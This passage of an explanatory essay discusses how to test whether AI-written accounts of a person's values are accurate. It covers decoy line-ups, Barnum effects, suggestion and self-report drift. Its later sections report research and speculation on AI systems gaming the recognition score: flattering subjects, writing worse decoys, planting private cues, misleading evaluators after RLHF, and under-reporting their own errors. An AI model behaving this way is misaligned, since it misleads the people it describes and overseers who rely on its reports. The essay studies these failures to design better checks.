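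In one of the failures, the agent seems to have just repeated a participant's earlier view. The participant had opposed a social tariff, a cheaper energy rate for households that struggle with bills, so Fell added that opposition to the description. When a later scenario included such a tariff, the agent opposed the proposal, but the participant was neutral. The agent apparently had too little of the participant's reasoning to predict when that view would change.

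An accurate account can still lead to wrong predictions. Fell points out that people's views on unfamiliar topics shift with the context, so there may be no stable answer to predict. Researchers can estimate how much this matters by having Nora answer the same 20 dilemmas twice, some weeks apart. If she gives the same answer to 16 of them, and her inconsistencies are random slips from a settled view, even a perfect account would predict only about 18 of her answers correctly. Her answers are also only claims about what she would do, so if she deceives herself about her candour, she can do so in the new dilemmas too.

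### Values that nearly everyone shares

Suppose eight of the ten statements in Nora's account fit nearly everyone, such as that she cares about the people close to her and dislikes cruelty. The swapped accounts contain much the same eight, so her choice depends on the other two. The account's builders may report that she recognised an account containing ten claims, but the test checked only two of them.

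If each of the eight statements is true of 95% of people, each of the other two is true of 30%, and all ten are independent, then all eight would fit a random stranger 66% of the time. The other two would both fit only 9% of the time.

The common statements can also be false without anyone finding out. Tomas may be one of the few people who don't care much about their families. If the system writes "you care about your family" for everybody, the statement will appear in every account in the line-up, so he can still pick his own by its remark about never owing anyone a favour.

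The opposite error affects people with ordinary values. Elena, another subject, has nearly the same priorities as the average person. Her account describes them accurately, but it fits the other subjects almost as well, so she does no better than chance in a line-up and her match effect is close to zero. Builders who discard accounts with low match effects would discard hers. Worse, they might adjust the system until it exaggerated her few oddities, which would make her account easier to recognise but less accurate.

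Fell's agents matched their participants best on questions where the participants agreed with one another. Fell concludes that alignment was better "when the agent description mattered less". During the interviews, every agent supported a social tariff, although some participants didn't. On a question that asked for a number, the agents' answers clustered around the middle of the scale, while the participants' answers varied widely. No participant could have noticed this, because each saw only their own agent. Fell suspects that the Barnum effect contributed to participants' trust in the agents. The study didn't test this by showing participants someone else's agent.

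Researchers should therefore report separately whether the account is true and whether the system learned it from the subject. Swapped accounts help test whether the system learned it from the subject. To test whether it is true, researchers can use a near-miss account that reverses one of the shared statements, which swapped accounts almost never do. Tomas would then have to choose between a version in which he cares about his family and one in which he doesn't. Printing beside each statement the share of other subjects who accept it would also help readers see which statements set Nora apart.

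Few people will choose a reversed statement such as "you would sooner be admired than see your family happy", even if it is true of them, so the test is least reliable for the values that people are most ashamed to lack.

Researchers also have a hard time crediting the system with discovering that Elena is ordinary. They can do so only by checking, across the whole study, whether the system writes ordinary accounts for subjects with ordinary questionnaire answers and unusual accounts for subjects with unusual ones.

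### Two theories and one recognisable subject

The value theory behind Nora's account may be wrong even if every line of the account is true and she recognises all of it, because an account based on habits of attention might fit her just as well as one based on ranked priorities.

Philosophers have long made a similar complaint about psychoanalysis. *The "Tally Argument" and the Validation of Psychoanalysis* (2022) describes the charge that one can explain patients' recovery without repression or insight, the mechanisms in Freud's theory. If so, their recovery doesn't support the theory. One can likewise explain Nora's choice without ranked priorities. A language model is trained on a great deal of writing about people, so an hour of her conversation may be enough for it to describe her well, whatever theory its instructions contain.

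The natural repair is to compare rival-theory accounts, giving each theory its own swapped decoys. If subjects pick out their ranked-priorities accounts 60% of the time and their attention accounts 58% of the time, the result favours neither theory. A larger difference could still come from the interview. Questions about hard choices supply plenty of material for a ranking, and questions about meaningful moments suit the attention theory. Researchers can separate the two influences by running both kinds of interview and writing both kinds of account from each. These are invented results:

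| | Interview about hard choices | Interview about meaningful moments |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects who recognise their ranked-priorities account | 65% | 50% |
| Subjects who recognise their attention account | 45% | 60% |

A study that used only the first interview would have found a 20-point advantage for ranked priorities. Averaged over both interviews, the advantage is 5 points, and each theory does better with its own questions.

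Researchers could also have the model write accounts under a sham theory that nobody believes, for example that everyone's values resemble one of the four seasons. This would work like the placebo in a drug trial. If subjects recognised their "autumn" accounts as often as those written under the two serious theories, the model's general skill would explain the recognition, and the results would support neither theory.

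The most informative test is a choice on which the accounts disagree. Suppose Nora's father moves in with her brother, and her firm offers her the promotion again, but accepting it would mean leaving a struggling colleague to cope alone. The ranked-priorities account predicts that she will accept, since her family no longer stands in the way. The attention account predicts that she will hesitate, because she notices people who are coping alone. What she does would count for one account and against the other, at least if both teams had written down their predictions.

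A theory that clearly wins has only done better than the other theories in the study. Wyman and Vyse's students could recognise their personality summaries but not their astrological ones, which is a good reason to prefer the personality test to astrology but doesn't show that personality consists of five traits.

### Accounts that change the subject

Nora may come to fit her account only because of the interview. Suppose she arrives with no firm view on whether honesty matters more to her than keeping the peace. The interviewer asks, "So when it came to it, honesty mattered more to you than the friendship?" She thinks about it and agrees. The system writes this down, and she later picks that account from the line-up. Her choice is sincere, and the account may be true of her by then, though it would not have been true before the interview.

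Sigmund Freud answered a version of this objection in a 1917 lecture. Critics had said that analysts put their discoveries into patients' minds by suggestion. Freud conceded that an analyst can easily turn a patient into a disciple who shares the analyst's mistaken beliefs, but he argued that this affects only the patient's intellect and leaves the illness untouched. In his view, patients overcome their inner conflicts only if what the analyst tells them to look for matches something real in them, and wrong interpretations drop out during treatment. He added that analysts distrust early improvements and dissolve the patient's emotional attachment to the analyst before treatment ends, so a lasting recovery cannot depend on that attachment.

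The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum named this the Tally Argument and reduced it to two premises, that only psychoanalysis can give patients correct insight into the unconscious causes of their neuroses and that only correct insight can cure them. If both were true, a lasting cure would show that the analyst's interpretations were correct.

Grünbaum (1986) replied in *Précis of The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* that what patients say in treatment tends to reflect the analyst's "self-fulfilling expectations" and so loses much of its value as evidence. Patients who recover may have responded to a placebo, and even some prominent analysts admit people improve just as much under rival therapies. He concluded that any good evidence for the theory would have to come from well-designed studies outside the clinic. Some critics say he misread Freud, who never relied on cures alone. In the same lecture,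 Freud pointed to patients with paranoia, whom he considered immune to suggestion and who produced the same ideas on their own.

Freud's concession that an analyst could get a patient to agree with almost anything matters more for value accounts than the dispute about cures does. He looked to recovery for proof instead, but Nora isn't ill, so she has no recovery that could confirm her account. A decoy test measures only her agreement, which Freud and Grünbaum both believed suggestion could produce.

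False feedback can change how people describe themselves. In *Misinformation Alters Personality Assessment Scores*, Shapland and Pezdek (2023) had people complete personality questionnaires, then showed them feedback implying that they had given higher or lower answers than they had. When people took the questionnaires again, their scores had moved in the direction of the feedback. Shapland's (2023) dissertation of the same title reports that the second session took place 48 hours after the first. Scores for anxiety and positive feelings went up or down with the feedback, while scores for negative feelings only went down. Favourable feedback produced larger changes, so a slightly flattering account may be the most likely to become true once people have read it.

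Anxiety and mood are presumably easier to shift than values, and 48 hours is a short time. Some participants may have remembered the false answers as their own and tried to be consistent. But choice blindness experiments found that political opinions can shift in the same way.

Fell saw similar shifts without any deception. Some participants preferred their agent's answer to their own, and a few changed their minds to match it. Fell observes that a person and an agent can come to agree because the agent adapts to the person, the person adapts to the agent, or both. He calls the process an "overtrust engine". People saw their agent improve as they corrected it, tested it on only a few questions and became attached to something they had helped to make. The study had 12 participants and no comparison group, so it can't show that taking part caused the trust. People might have trusted a finished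 agent just as much.

To look for influence, researchers can have Nora write down her priorities before the interview and seal them, so that neither the system nor the interviewer sees them. If she recorded them only before reading the account, researchers would miss any influence from the interview. She states her priorities again after the decoy test and two months later. If the account says that she puts candour before peace, and she agrees with it after the test, researchers can check whether she ranked them that way in the sealed record.

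| Sealed before the interview | Two months later | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Candour first | Candour first | The system found a priority she already had |
| Peace first | Peace first | The system influenced her briefly |
| Peace first | Candour first | The influence lasted, or she learned something about herself |

People's answers also drift on their own, so some subjects should give the interview but read nothing until the two months are over. The comparison should cover only the priorities on which a subject's sealed statement contradicts the account. If subjects who have read the account move towards it on 30% of these priorities, and those still waiting do so on 12%, reading it explains the 18-point difference. To check whether the interview itself changes people's answers, researchers could have the system write some accounts from chats that predate the study.

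The last row of the table remains a problem. One of Fell's participants had objected to automated control of his appliances. After reading his agent's answer, he realised that he objected only to other people controlling them and was happy to use smart controls himself. He seems to have discovered something about his own view rather than given in to the agent's, but a persuasive false account could produce the same feeling. As with the revised self-ratings in the workplace study, researchers could check whether an equally well-argued but false near-miss account changes people's views as much.

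### When recognition becomes the target

Builders who measure a system with the decoy test may also want to use the score to choose between versions of the system or to train it. Either use rewards whatever makes subjects pick the real account, including the faults described above.

Luck is the smallest part of the problem. Suppose a company tries 20 versions, each on 20 subjects with line-ups of four, and that in the long run 40% of subjects would recognise their own accounts, whichever version wrote them. On average, about 12 of the best-scoring version's 20 subjects, or 60%, will choose correctly, although that version is no better than the rest. Testing it on new subjects corrects this.

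Testing on new subjects doesn't help if people really do recognise the top-scoring version's accounts more often, but for the wrong reason. Suppose the versions differ as much in how well they flatter each person as in how accurate they are, that flattery and accuracy are unrelated, and that both add equally to the score. On average, half of the improvement in score from choosing the top-scoring version will then come from better flattery.

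Older evidence suggests that a model trained on people's judgments can learn to win their approval without being right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to approve. The study concluded that an imperfect reward led models to exploit evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them even when the answers were wrong. It also tested a perfect reward, which a model earned only by answering correctly or by writing a program that passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell, partly because the models' explanations were unconvincing. Making a value account more accurate might likewise fail to improve its decoy score.

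Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a milder effect in more recent work. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage flattery, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a language model turn each into criteria for grading responses. They trained some copies of a small model to score well on these criteria, and others to score well on criteria for the opposite values. After 1,000 steps of training, the first group wrongly agreed 39.9% of the time and the second 36.9%, a gap of 3 points, compared with 0.3 points after ten steps. When the researchers chose 20 values at random instead, the effects went in both directions.

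The criteria for one of the 20 values, user-centricity, rewarded responses that "treat the user as the authority on their own situation". A builder who trains a system on subjects' choices follows the same rule, because only the subject decides which account is right.

The same researchers found evidence against the simplest version of this worry. They examined three large collections of human judgments that developers can use for training. Judges favoured the more agreeable of two responses overall, but ties were the most common result. The more agreeable response led by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and its lead was often largest where the user was right. In the third collection, when users had made unsupported claims about themselves, judges favoured the less agreeable response by 7.7 points. So people don't always reward flattery, and training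 on their choices needn't produce much of it, though how much it produces in value accounts is unknown.

A system that writes both the account and the decoys can also raise its score by writing worse decoys. Strangers would notice if the decoys were dull, but not if the system had learned from the interview that Nora hates to think of herself as timid and had put a hint of timidity into every decoy. No published experiment seems to have tested whether models do this with value accounts, but training on the score would reward it.

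To fix this, another model or a person should write the decoys, without seeing the subject's interview or having a stake in the score. The writer of a near-miss account has to see the real account, but not the interview transcript. Swapped accounts are partly protected, even though one system writes them all. Tomas's real account serves as Nora's decoy, so the system can't make it repellent to her without knowing that she will read it, and making it dull would hurt the system's score with Tomas.

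Separate authorship doesn't stop the system from learning to fill the real account with private signals. After enough training it might write "you keep watch over someone who would never ask for it", which contains no name or event but would immediately remind Nora of her father. Editors will remove only some of these lines.

Builders can detect this kind of learning by testing the system against unseen decoys, of a kind they never used in training or in choosing between versions. If subjects pick the real account 70% of the time against the familiar decoys, but only 45% of the time against a new kind that is equally well matched and differs from the real account by as many claims, then much of the system's apparent skill was specific to the decoys it trained on. An outside group should keep the unseen decoys and retire each set once the builders learn how their system did on it, because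 they will be tempted to fix whatever it failed. But a flattering account of Nora's ideal self would beat the new decoys as easily as the old ones.

Builders also should not rely on a system's review of its own claims to judge its accuracy. Sun and colleagues had their 12 models review their own claims about the imaginary users. The models that reported the fewest unsupported claims tended to make the most, with a correlation of −0.60. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.90 to 0.06, so there may be no true relationship. But the result doesn't support choosing a system because it reports few errors. Each model's review was moderately good at ranking that model's own claims, so builders can reasonably use it to decide which lines to check first.

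Behaviour is the check that depends least on the subject's opinion of herself. A reader who has seen only Nora's account writes down what she will do in situations likely to arise over the next six months, and other readers do the same from swapped accounts. Nora doesn't see the predictions, because she might try to live up to them. Afterwards she reports what happened, and where possible so does someone who was there. She may have to choose between being candid and keeping the peace only twice in that time, which is too few choices to judge her account. But 100 subjects would supply about 200 such choices, enough to show whether the system's accounts predict behaviour noticeably better than swapped ones do.

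Builders should say beforehand whether silence on both occasions would mean that Nora values peace or that she lost her nerve, since afterwards they could make either answer fit. Behaviour also stops being an independent check once builders train the system on it. The system would learn to favour claims that are easy to confirm, such as that Nora will phone her father this week, and leave out harder ones about what she would give up for him.
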